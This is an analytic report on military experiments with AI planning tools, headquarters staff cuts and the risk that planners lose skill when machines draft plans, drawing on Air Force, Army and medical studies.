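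Some DASH tools also gave wrong answers because the Air Force had not supplied any weather data. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the experiments, pointed out that a person would consider the weather automatically. A human plan made separately could expose this kind of gap.

### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48

DASH-3, in September 2025, gave people and machines a wider range of problems. The operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain, and SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes them as a mix of junior and senior people. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official results. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 percent.

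Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift, and put the operators under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, and the people forgot or misremembered much of it. They also used unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

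The company that made the best tool, by contrast, had in advance standardized the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its software could process. A fairer test would have given the operators an equally well-organized briefing, or given the software the original 20 pages.

The headline also compares the best tool with people's overall performance. Selecting the top scorer tends to overstate its ability somewhat. If seven tools each had a true success rate of 80 percent, and judges scored 20 plans from each, the top score would average about 91 percent. Those extra 11 points are far too few to explain a gap of 49 points, but the scores of the other tools and of the best human crew would show how typical the gap was. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives those scores or reports whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

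The 48 percent figure is discouraging for independent planning. A commander who asked these operators for one rival plan would have received an unusable one about half the time. If they made three, and the soundness of each plan did not depend on the others, the chance of at least one sound plan would be 1 − 0.52³, or 86 percent. The true chance would be lower, because planners under the same pressure and with the same gaps in their knowledge would tend to fail together. The result counts most against hurried human plans for unfamiliar problems and much less against planners working on operations they know.

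A viability score covers only part of what a commander needs. It resembles the Army's tests of whether a plan is feasible and suitable, but it does not measure whether the plans differ significantly from one another, so a tool could score 97 percent by producing a hundred versions of the same attack.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator who began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" and "a good foundation". Editing a good draft is often sensible, but it means starting from the AI's plan instead of planning first. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

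Later experiments have kept the same emphasis. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports on a two-week trial in May 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes the trial as the next stage, with several AI tools working together. Ohlund's early findings were again faster decisions and a greater "volume of viable options". *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a further DASH in which researchers collected data on the operators' workload. These data are useful because a tool that frees people's attention could in principle leave them more of it for making their own plan.

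The Air Force now plans to use the same tools for both sides of a war game. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, as saying they apply "equally well" to exploring the enemy's courses of action. Using the same tools for both sides could hide a blind spot. A tool that omits a southern bridge when it plans a division's attack may also omit it when it plans the enemy's counterattack, and the war game would then make a northern crossing look safer than it is. Niewood recognizes that adversaries may think differently, and the Air Force is consulting the intelligence agencies about them.

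### Three trials at the Staff College

The Army's Command and General Staff College has tried language models on work closer to the military decision-making process (MDMP). Its mission analysis trial compared a team of 14 students with a team of two students and a set of AI agents. The larger team spent four and a half hours on analysis and half an hour on slides, then rehearsed. The smaller team spent an hour setting up its agents and an hour generating the products. Its speed advantage could grow on a second problem, because some of the setup would already exist.

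The agents' briefing lacked risk assessments and some other elements because, according to Small Wars Journal, the agents' instructions had gaps. Its intelligence section scored only 30 percent against the students' version because the agents could describe maps but not draw them. The trial compared only two teams on a single scenario, so differences between the students could account for some of the result. It also ended before anyone had drafted a course of action.

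A larger trial on 12 November 2025 tested AI in the next stages of planning. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes two groups of 16 officers who spent three days developing courses of action for a campaign in the Pacific, then war-gamed them with an AI agent that determined the result of each turn. The two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams without AI completed one or two. Even if nine is the total for both groups, each completed four or five, at least twice as many as a team without AI.

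The officers with AI found 40 percent more risks and branches (points where the plan might have to change) than those without. In the sixth turn, the agent identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the logistics planners had missed. But some of the 40 percent may come from playing more turns. If a team without AI found ten risks in two turns, or five per turn, a team with AI that found fourteen in four or five turns would have found about three per turn. Extra turns are a benefit, though a staff could also get them by starting earlier.

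The instructors and students who wrote the article also count hundreds of simulated repetitions within each turn, and so equate nine turns with 900. Repeating a turn shows how much its outcome depends on luck, but it doesn't produce another plan.

The officers in this trial developed their COAs before the agent judged them, an order that favours independence. They repeatedly overruled the agent, for example by making enemy missiles deadlier when it underestimated them. The article does not report how the COAs changed as a result, or whether the extra risks changed which COA anyone preferred.

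In the college's smaller war game of two courses of action (COAs), the wording of the officers' prompts could have affected the preference for one over the other. They used the detailed prompt, which favoured friendly forces, throughout for the first COA. For the second, they gave one agent that prompt and another the shorter one. A staff that compared the first COA's results with the second's results from the shorter prompt would have favoured the first for reasons unrelated to its merits. Small Wars Journal does not report such a comparison, but a hurried staff could easily make one. Testing every plan with the same prompt, including a rival plan made by people, would avoid this problem.

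The college has also used a model to play the higher headquarters that issues the orders, as *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes. In such an exercise, the model can frame the problem before the students begin their own mission analysis.

### "The machine said it was okay"

The clearest observation of a machine's plan hindering a team comes from the Army War College, whose researchers first used Donovan, an AI system from Scale AI, in a week-long classified war game in May 2025. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that Donovan guessed figures such as movement times instead of calculating them, could not reason about geography, and needed help to recall earlier exchanges. These faults remained because the programme that paid for the licences could not pay for further development.

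Because of that experience, the organizers of the July game described earlier discouraged the team that had Donovan from using it at the start. The players were on a course for staff officers of theatre armies, which support all US Army forces in a region, and the game concerned the Pacific. The team still built on Donovan's first plan and took half an hour to see that the plan did not account for resource limits. Even then, one member objected that the machine had said it was okay.

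Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the recommendation anchored the team, stifled its creativity and delayed corrections for so long that the team nearly lost the game. The member's remark is a clear example of automation bias, because the evidence against the plan was already available. The half-hour delay is harder to interpret. It fits the laboratory work on anchoring, but the shortage may also have been difficult to see until play had used up some of the resources. A flawed draft from a colonel might have delayed the team just as long.

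Separating these explanations would have required teams that received the same flawed plan from a person and teams that received no plan. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential".

In the college's exercise that month on a Chinese cyberattack, by contrast, the students ended with a proposal far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Perhaps they resisted the recommendation because they already had opinions about how aggressive a policy should be, while few people have an opinion about a supply plan before they have done the calculations. If so, a staff most needs to make its own first estimate for the parts of a plan where it has no strong intuition.

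### Seventeen human plans for one order

Unlike the American trials, NATO's 2025 Locked Shields exercise in defending computer networks had 17 teams of experts each make their own plan from the same scenario and order. Sarjakivi's *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compares these plans with plans made by AI agents, looking at which systems to protect first and how to divide the available resources. Sarjakivi, who led the winning Finnish team in 2022, concludes that AI can greatly speed up such planning but that people must still work with it in a complex operation.

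A collection like this could show how often people have an idea that a machine lacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that six of the 17 teams protected a water plant first and the AI never did. A headquarters that picked one team at random as its rival planners would have a 35 percent chance of getting the idea. The chance would rise to 60 percent with two teams and 76 percent with three. Variety among human planners matters because a second or third team adds nothing if all 17 think alike. The paper's abstract gives no figure for how much the real plans differed.

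Defending a network also differs from planning a river crossing. The teams were prioritizing systems from a known list, so a machine could hardly leave one out. Planners on land more often miss an option because nobody has listed it.

### What Marine students used a language model for

At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a few students had access to a language model in four of the five planning exercises held in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report that the model's value was most obvious in divergent thinking, producing many possibilities before narrowing them down. If this is right, a staff that wants more options has a reason to consult a machine.

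The evidence is thin, however. Chapa and Cantu relied on surveys and on the vendor's record of how often students used the tool. Use was highest during mission analysis, which they identify with divergent thinking. But students may have used it most then because mission analysis comes early, when a new tool is still interesting, and because it involves a lot of reading, which language models do quickly. Nobody measured whether the students' ideas became more varied. The few who kept using the tool in later steps reported better answers there, so practice may have mattered as much as the kind of thinking.

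Students also used the model more when working outside their own specialty. An artillery officer was more eager to consult it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. People have the most to learn from a machine in unfamiliar fields, but they are also least able to spot its errors there. When the final exercise gave more students jobs in their own field, they often found the model's answers redundant. A headquarters short of specialists should therefore expect its machine to have the most influence on the parts of a plan that nobody present knows well.

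Students in small groups often consulted one another instead of the model. Chapa and Cantu see this as an obstacle and recommend set points at which teams must bring in AI output. However, the habit is worth preserving for at least the first hour to keep the students' planning independent. This is compatible with using AI output later, because Chapa and Cantu also suggest that planners compare their own analysis with the AI's, which requires them to do some analysis first.

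### Speed and viability, but not variety

| Trial | AI system | What the organizers measured or observed |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 and DASH-3 | Tools from unnamed companies and an Air Force team | Speed, number of plans, viability |
| Staff College, mission analysis | Agents on models equivalent to GPT-4.1 | Time, equivalence to the students' briefing |
| Staff College, November war game | Custom agent on the Army's Vantage platform | Turns completed, risks and branches found |
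| War College games | Donovan, running GPT-4o | Researchers' observations |
| Locked Shields | Planning agents | Priorities and allocation of resources, compared with human plans |
| Marine college | Tool that could run different language models | Frequency of use, students' opinions |

The errors in these trials do not show the limits of AI planners in late 2026, because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and developers built the DASH-2 tools in two weeks. A current system may well calculate a movement table correctly and detect that a plan exceeds its resources. The findings about the players' behaviour are likely to stay relevant for longer. People who deferred to a weak model will probably defer to a strong one, with better reason, and check less often for the rare serious error.

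As models improve, the measures used to date also become less informative. Once nearly every machine plan is viable, viability no longer helps a commander choose between them, and the options missing from the set matter more. None of the published results include a count of the different main ideas in the human and machine plans. The mission analysis trial came closest to measuring how human and machine work differed, but it treated every departure from the students' briefing as a shortfall.

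*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025) compares language models with military officers on ten real battles, with names, dates and places removed. The researchers judged answers partly by how well they matched what had happened. This is a reasonable test of whether a model understands cause and effect, but a promising plan that no general tried would get little credit.

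The published results also don't show whether a human plan ever changed a commander's choice. Most of the trials had no commander choosing between rival plans, and none is needed to score a tool's speed or a plan's viability. In *Agentic Warfare*, even Scale AI, which sells these systems, calls experiments with AI in war games "fragmented, weakly instrumented" and says they yield too little comparative evidence to guide doctrine or purchasing.

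### The missing trial

A trial of independent planning would have to record which options reach a commander and which one the commander picks. A staff college could run it as follows.

1. The organizers run an AI planner on a large pool of exercise problems. A panel of experienced planners, with weeks to work instead of hours, settles on the best plan for each. The organizers keep equal numbers of problems on which the machine offered that plan and on which it missed it.
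2. They assign staff groups at random to one of three methods. Some groups edit the machine's options, some seal a plan of their own before opening them, and some split into two teams, one with the AI planner and one without. All groups get the same number of person-hours, so those that only edit can spend the extra time criticizing the machine's work.
3. An editor puts all the plans into the same format. Officers acting as commanders then choose one without knowing which came from the machine.
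4. Judges who also don't know the source count the main ideas and key assumptions in each set of plans.

The main result would be how often the commander picks the panel's best plan under each method. The problems the machine solved matter as much as those it missed, because they show how often a weaker human plan displaces a better machine plan.

Deleting the best plan from any set of machine plans would be easier, but it would exaggerate the benefit of human planners. People find some problems hard for the same reasons that machines do, and random deletion removes that overlap. Deletion is the right method for a separate test of deliberate steering, in which the organizers secretly instruct the AI planner to withhold an option or argue against it.

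Choosing the problems in advance also keeps the trial to a practical size. With the earlier model's invented figures and a correlation of 0.5, the human team improves only about 3.4 decisions in 100. On ordinary problems, the organizers would need roughly 2,800 decisions for each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small.

On problems where the machine missed the best plan, the same human team would lead the commander to it about 11 percent of the time. If groups that only edited the machine's options never did so, about 70 decisions for each method would be enough. Twelve staff groups working on six such problems each would supply 72. The real number would need to be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same group resemble one another and some editors would find the missing plan. The problems that the machine solved would be additional.

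The panel is the weakest part of this design. Its members share the doctrine of the people they are judging and might mark down an unorthodox plan that would have worked. The organizers could reduce this problem by letting the panel rate several plans as equally good and by war-gaming any plan its members disagree about. Another weakness is that commanders risk nothing by choosing an unusual plan in an exercise, so they may be more open to one than they would be in war.

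Reviewing plans from past exercises would be a cheaper first step than running a new one. If the Air Force kept the plans from DASH-2 and DASH-3, judges could sort a sample of them by main idea and count the ideas that only people produced. Researchers could do the same with the 17 plans from Locked Shields. If people almost never produced a workable idea that the machine did not, the larger trial would be hard to justify for that kind of problem.

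## Headquarters cuts and the people left to plan in parallel

A headquarters can have a human team plan in parallel with an AI planner only if it has people to spare. Since the spring of 2025, the US Army has been cutting headquarters posts and preparing to bring AI into the staffs that plan operations. Officials have justified the cuts as a way to get more combat soldiers and less bureaucracy, and have not claimed that AI can do the work. Whatever the reason, the cuts leave fewer people to write a second plan, and some advocates of AI want staffs to shrink further.

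### What the Army cut and why

On 30 April 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to reorganize. The next day, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, launched the Army Transformation Initiative. In *Letter to the Force* (Driscoll and George, 2025), they announced that the Army would cut 1,000 staff positions at Department of the Army headquarters. They wanted to fill combat units, and wrote that every role "must sharpen the spear or be cut away". They mentioned AI only in a separate passage on new equipment, where they promised it would speed up decisions in command posts. Driscoll said more bluntly that the Army was "cutting some of the bloat", as quoted in *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force* (Collins, 2025).

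The Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2026) describes the two large mergers that followed. The Pentagon was also shrinking its civilian workforce, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Civilian Workforce* (2026).

| Change | When | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Army headquarters loses 1,000 staff positions | Announced May 2025 | Fill combat units |
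| Army Futures Command merges with Training and Doctrine Command | October 2025 | Put the design, development and generation of forces under one headquarters |
| Forces Command merges with Army North and Army South | December 2025 | Focus on homeland defence and on allies in the Americas |
| Pentagon civilian workforce falls by 9.9 percent | During 2025 | Streamline operations, improve readiness, put critical missions first |

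None of these stated purposes depends on AI, and most of the posts were not in the plans cells of divisions or corps. The Department of the Army sets policy and budgets and does not plan battles. Futures Command and Training and Doctrine Command prepared the Army for future wars. Army North and Army South planned operations, but the Congressional Research Service does not give the number of planners lost in their merger. The Army is also converting infantry brigades of about 4,500 soldiers into mobile brigades of about 1,900. Brigade staffs may shrink too, but these figures do not count staff separately.

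The civilian cuts are larger but harder to connect to planning. The Pentagon had 793,155 civilian employees at the start of 2025 and 714,780 a year later. Many of these employees worked in hospitals, accounting offices or repair depots. Some senior headquarters were already making cuts. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officer, planned to lose 138 full-time civilian positions in fiscal year 2025, or 9.8 percent of its civilian workforce.

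Civilians matter to a planning staff partly because officers change jobs every few years and civilians often stay. Officials told GAO that the reductions had improved some organizations but caused them to lose institutional knowledge. More than 46,000 people left by accepting an offer to resign on paid leave, so the knowledge lost depended largely on who chose to go. A headquarters could ask to exempt people it needed, but Hegseth had directed that exemptions be rare. The law required the Pentagon to analyse how such cuts would affect workload, readiness and operational effectiveness, but GAO found that some organizations may not have done this fully.

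The Army has enough soldiers for second planning teams but has given other units priority over headquarters. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 would add 18,300 soldiers to the authorized total for 2026, mostly for air defence, artillery, cyber operations and defence against drones. Its divisions have already lost their red-team posts and the school that trained people for them.

Hegseth told Congress in May 2026 that the Pentagon was reconsidering parts of the initiative, but he was answering questions about helicopters, so a review might not restore any headquarters posts. In October 2026, the Army renamed the part of its merged command that leads experiments with new ways of fighting. It is now called Army Futures and Autonomous Systems (Sampson, 2026, *LaNeve to industry*).

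### AI on the same timetable

Hegseth's order also told the Army to enable "AI-driven command and control" by 2027 in its theater, corps and division headquarters, where staffs plan large operations. Hegseth set the deadline and the cuts in the same memo but did not give either as a reason for the other, so the public record shows only that they coincide.

The timing could still make staffs depend on AI. A headquarters that loses people for budgetary reasons still has the same orders to write, and the obvious way to cope is to use a tool that drafts them. Something similar happened in a very different kind of work at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces. It lost human resources staff during the 2025 reductions, and officials told GAO that automating human resources processes had cut manual tasks by 30 percent. A plans cell that responded the same way would keep producing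 orders but have nobody to write a rival option. Although the cut would have had nothing to do with AI, AI would make it hard to reverse because the headquarters would seem to be coping.

Congress may have trouble seeing this. The Congressional Research Service notes that it is unclear whether the Army has a detailed plan for the initiative. It suggests that Congress ask how the Army will measure the initiative's effects and whether the mergers have made staffing and planning more efficient. The efficiency question is fair for a merger, but a parallel human team does badly on any ordinary measure of efficiency because it works on a problem that another team is already solving. Congress could also ask how many headquarters still have enough planners to run two teams at once.

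These are all American cuts, and other armed forces may make different choices.

### Twenty people and two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a striking figure in favour of small AI-equipped staffs. It describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to Probasco, the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the American cell in the Iraq War. The Iraq cell, which many consider the most efficient in US military history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members."

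Probasco cites no source for this comparison and does not explain what "performance" means. The study draws on interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors who worked on Maven, but quotes none of them by name. Most of them had reason to be proud of the system. The study is about how they built Maven, and Probasco deliberately left out operational details.

The two figures may also cover different groups. The corps figure covers people in the cell, but the Iraq figure could include everyone who supported the cell from elsewhere. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven, and their engineers updated it in 90-day cycles, but the corps's figure of 20 does not include them. The corps also achieved its result in exercises that ended with units firing at practice targets, whereas the cell in Iraq was fighting a war.

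The saving is probably real even if the ratio is wrong. Without Maven, the soldiers who coordinate artillery and air strikes lack easy access to satellite images and have to seek approval for each strike by hand. Even if the fair comparison were 200 people against 20, the corps would have needed 90 percent fewer people.

But the figure is about targeting, in which a cell repeats a known series of steps. It finds a possible target, identifies and locates it, checks whether an attack would be lawful, ranks it against other targets and assigns it to a unit that can fire. A cell may do this hundreds of times, and observers can count the targets and time each step. Army leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a single cell of 20 could give each decision an average of 72 seconds of one person's time.

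A division's plan is a single product that takes days, and much of the difficulty is deciding what the problem is. In the river example, a targeting cell with Maven could quickly find and rank the enemy guns that cover the northern crossing site, but it would have no reason to ask whether the division should cross in the south instead. Part of the saving in targeting might carry over to planning, since planners also spend hours collecting and passing on information, but that saving does not show how many people a staff needs to think of an option that the machine missed. Parallel planning relies on people repeating each other's work as a safeguard, whereas in targeting such repetition is usually a waste unless the second person is checking for mistakes.

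### How small a staff should be

Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) make the fullest case for small staffs in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*. They argue that staffs divided into sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and so on, a structure inherited from Napoleon's time, are too slow for war against an enemy that uses AI. They propose three replacement structures, all with far fewer people.

- In the Networked Staff, each section keeps a few officers, who review the work of an AI agent for that section.
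- In the Relational Staff, several groups of AI agents each produce a complete plan within seconds, and the commander chooses between them.
- In the Adaptive Staff, a small team works through a planning agent. Other agents adjust its plans as supplies, readiness and the enemy's position change.

The Relational Staff comes closest to offering rival options. In Jensen and Strohmeyer's example, the commander asks one group of agents to plan a defence that wears down the enemy and another to plan an early attack by artillery and missiles. The two plans would really differ, but only because the commander thought of both ideas. Jensen and Strohmeyer concede that this design depends heavily on the commander, who may lack the experience to ask the right questions.

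Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff, in which people and the planning agent develop options together. This may well produce good plans quickly, but it gives nobody the job of planning without the agent. They also want officers who can check the AI's recommendations and take over when networks fail. Those officers would be the natural choice for a parallel planning team, but a very small staff would need all of them to run the agents.

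The evidence for the Adaptive Staff is weak. Officers helped develop and test the designs in three workshops, but the final preference came from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The models evaluated each design against three Chinese campaigns (a blockade, a missile and air bombardment, and a landing). Their agreement is poor evidence of how a real staff would perform, especially since different models tend to give similar answers.

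The study also has backers with a stake in its conclusions. CSIS's summary, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, discloses that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded the work. It lists Strohmeyer as director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, which makes Thunderforge and Donovan and gains if headquarters replace people with AI planners. Scale AI also helped build the data for CSIS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Rethink the Unified Command Plan*, which criticizes bloated staffs as well. These ties don't make the argument wrong, and Jensen and Strohmeyer themselves call for war games that compare staff designs, with evaluators from outside the armed forces.

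Large headquarters are easy to find and destroy, which is a reason to keep staffs small even without language models. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), an article about the CSIS study, shows an image of a brigade's electronic emissions during training, with the command posts glowing bright red. A second planning team in the same tents would make the target bigger. The team could work from somewhere safer, but it would then have to receive the original reports over a connection that the enemy might cut.

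Richards and Arrington (2026) are more cautious in *The Machine Staff*. They want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while the part that coordinates and answers for it stays largely intact. They would start with the running estimate, a staff section's constantly updated assessment of its field, such as how much fuel the division has and how long it will last. They also value having more than one person who can do a job, because a headquarters may lose its network or a section chief during a crisis.

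This would preserve more planners than Jensen and Strohmeyer's designs, but it could still weaken a rival plan. The people who produce information are often the ones who can tell whether the machine's account is right. An intelligence analyst who compiles reports by hand may notice that the only evidence against the southern bridge is two days old. If the headquarters automates that work and abolishes the post, the remaining planners may base their own plan on a summary they cannot check. Richards and Arrington want the smaller staff to have more expertise per officer, which would help if those officers still read some of the original reports.

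They propose that the Pentagon test their idea by trying different staff designs at one headquarters. The pilot could also record whether each design leaves enough people to make a plan without AI. Evidence from a single headquarters would be limited, since the results would depend partly on its commander, but it would be better than answers from three language models.

In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a civilian strategic planner in the Pentagon, examines paperwork there. Canter divides a task into five stages, which are setting a requirement, assigning it, analysing the problem, writing the product and following up. Canter thinks AI is best suited to assignment because it can search organization charts and regulations to find the responsible office. Canter once received a task that was already weeks overdue after going to several wrong offices. Canter considers analysis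 the riskiest stage to automate and wants officers to frame the problem themselves before they turn to AI.

Automating assignment would save time without removing anyone who thinks about the problem, but it would free few planning hours because planners do not spend most of their day routing papers. Canter also considers a riskier use, in which offices are skipped when software rates a task as too urgent to consult them all. This could prevent a late decision, but Canter warns that it could also make thinking more uniform. The skipped office might be the one that would have objected.

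### What happens to 66 saved hours

In the Staff College's mission analysis trial, the team of 14 used 70 person-hours and the pair with AI agents used 4. A headquarters can use the 66 person-hours saved to staff a parallel planning team or to justify cutting the people who would form one.

Suppose a headquarters has 14 planners and five hours. Two planners use the AI for two hours, and the other 12 do their own analysis without seeing the result. The 12 have 60 person-hours, only 10 fewer than the full team would have. The two who used the AI can spend their remaining three hours checking its work against the order. The commander gets two analyses in the time that one used to take.

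The table shows what happens if the headquarters cuts posts or shortens the deadline instead. It includes time for a separate human team only if nobody on that team has worked with the AI.

| Planners | Time allowed | Total person-hours | Hours for a separate human team | Share of the original 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5 hours | 70 | 60 | 86% |
| 8 | 5 hours | 40 | 30 | 43% |
| 2 | 5 hours | 10 | 0 | 0 |
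| 14 | 2 hours | 28 | 24 | 34% |
| 2 | 2 hours | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A headquarters with eight planners could still form a separate team of six, the size the UK Ministry of Defence considers ideal for a red team, but one with only two planners could not. With five hours, those two would still have time to write down the problem and their assumptions before opening the AI's output. If the commander wanted the answer in two hours, even that step would leave them less time to use the AI.

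A shorter deadline therefore uses up the saving just as a staff cut does. With all 14 planners but only two hours, the separate team has 24 person-hours instead of 60, so a commander who expects the first analysis sooner could lose most of the second without cutting any posts.

The saving may also be smaller than 66 hours, because the AI briefing was only 60 percent equivalent to the students' version. If making up the rest took 40 percent of the original work, the headquarters would need another 28 person-hours, and the saving would fall to 38 hours. This rough estimate covers only mission analysis.

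Even saving 66 hours on each mission analysis would not justify abolishing 12 posts. A full-time post provides roughly 1,800 working hours a year, so 12 posts provide 21,600. To free that much time, the AI would have to save 66 hours on about 327 mission analyses a year, nearly one a day. It would presumably save time on other tasks too, but a headquarters should add up those savings before it cuts posts. Otherwise it will lose hours the AI never freed, including the time planners spend visiting units, checking reports and covering for one another.

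Units that already use AI mostly say they want to spend the time it saves on thinking. The brigade officers from the 101st Airborne, writing for the Modern War Institute, call this "cognitive time", in which the commander and staff can work to understand the problem. Moore (2026), in *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, reports that the division's logistics section uses AI for first drafts of orders and saves about five days of preparation. Moore writes that such tools free the staff for critical thinking and complex problems, and does not mention cutting posts. The division's commander, Major General Curtis Taylor, also wants to free soldiers for combat training.

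These are all good uses of time, but none requires anyone to write a second plan. Freed hours tend to go to the most urgent work, which is rarely checking a plan that already looks finished. A commander who wants a rival plan would have to reserve people for it before the AI arrives, for example by assigning three of the 14 planners to start each problem from the original order. In five hours, those three would have 15 person-hours, too few for a complete mission analysis but enough to write their own problem statement and list of assumptions.

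## Whether planners keep the skill when machines do the drafting

A commander who reserves three planners for a rival plan gains little if they can no longer plan without the machine. A logistics officer who has not worked out fuel needs by hand for two years may lose the skill. A captain whose first job is to edit the AI planner's drafts may never learn to start from a blank page. Officers who can still plan may lose the confidence to disagree with the machine. If they estimate that a crossing needs ten hours and then see the machine's figure of six, they may assume that they made a mistake.

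Skill loss among trained planners could show within months, but a failure to train new ones may go unnoticed for years because older officers make up for it. Suppose all nine members of a plans cell learned to plan without AI, and each year three of them are replaced by people who have only worked with it. Six of the nine can still plan without AI after one year, and none can after three.

### Many warnings, few measurements

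Military writers have published more warnings than data on this question. In Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), Adam Ropelewski argues that relying too much on algorithms could weaken leaders' initiative. Modern War Institute's *Warfare at the Speed of Thought* raises the possibility that leaders will gradually lose the ability to think independently. The staff college trials compared staffs with and without AI or recorded how students used it. The published accounts include no later test of the same officers without AI, so they can't show whether the officers' own planning got better or worse.

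There is slightly more evidence about officers' confidence to challenge the machine. At the Army War College, a player defended a flawed plan because the machine had said it was okay. *Teach AI Without Losing Military Judgment*, a blog post, reports an observation by Matthew Woessner, who writes about officers' education, that students will argue with classmates but defer to a chatbot. If this is common, officers could stop challenging the machine even while they can still plan well. But Woessner's observation is an impression reported secondhand, and some students may defer because the chatbot is usually right.

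Woessner (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education*, wants teachers at staff colleges to ensure that AI does not replace students' own progress in reading, writing and critical thinking. Jim Lacey sees less need to worry, replying that these colleges are not "grade school" and that their students arrive knowing how to read and write. Hoffman (2026), in *AI and Critical Thinking*, worries about future students, since today's undergraduates may become officers with weaker critical thinking if they use AI heavily.

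Lacey may be right about today's students, and Hoffman may be right about future ones. Most majors now at staff college finished university before chatbots were common, but officers who used them throughout their degrees will arrive in the 2030s. Planning also takes more than the ability to read and write, so even today's students could miss out on a skill they came to learn.

### Experienced doctors, with and without AI

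The best-known evidence of skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using such software on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the clinics introduced the software, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

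The fall may have had other causes. The clinics did 1,382 examinations, up from 795 over a similar period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thinks the extra work could explain the result. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, less often than they had without it a few months earlier, as one would expect if busier clinics or different patients had lowered detection generally. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they call for trials to determine the cause.

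A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

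| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, in the months when they also used it | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not studied |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not studied | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not studied | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. People who expect the software to point things out may look less carefully on days when it is off, then recover once it is permanently removed. If so, a planner who uses AI every day and occasionally writes a rival plan is more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones, and might plan worst on the days when the commander wants an independent view.

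The Norwegian result does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95 percent confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. AI had not measurably improved their detection, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss.

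### Pilots who could steer but lost their place

Finding a polyp mostly means noticing something on a screen, whereas planning involves keeping track of a changing situation and working out what comes next. Research on airline pilots separates this kind of thinking from manual skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away their automation piece by piece.

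The pilots could still steer without autopilot or guidance on how to move the controls. On the approach to the airport area, they stayed on course in 47 of 48 assigned segments, although they missed their assigned speed more often than with the autopilot. They did much worse when navigating without the flight computer, and only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Nearly all could operate the older navigation equipment, but they made serious mistakes because they lost track of where the aircraft was and what they had to do next.

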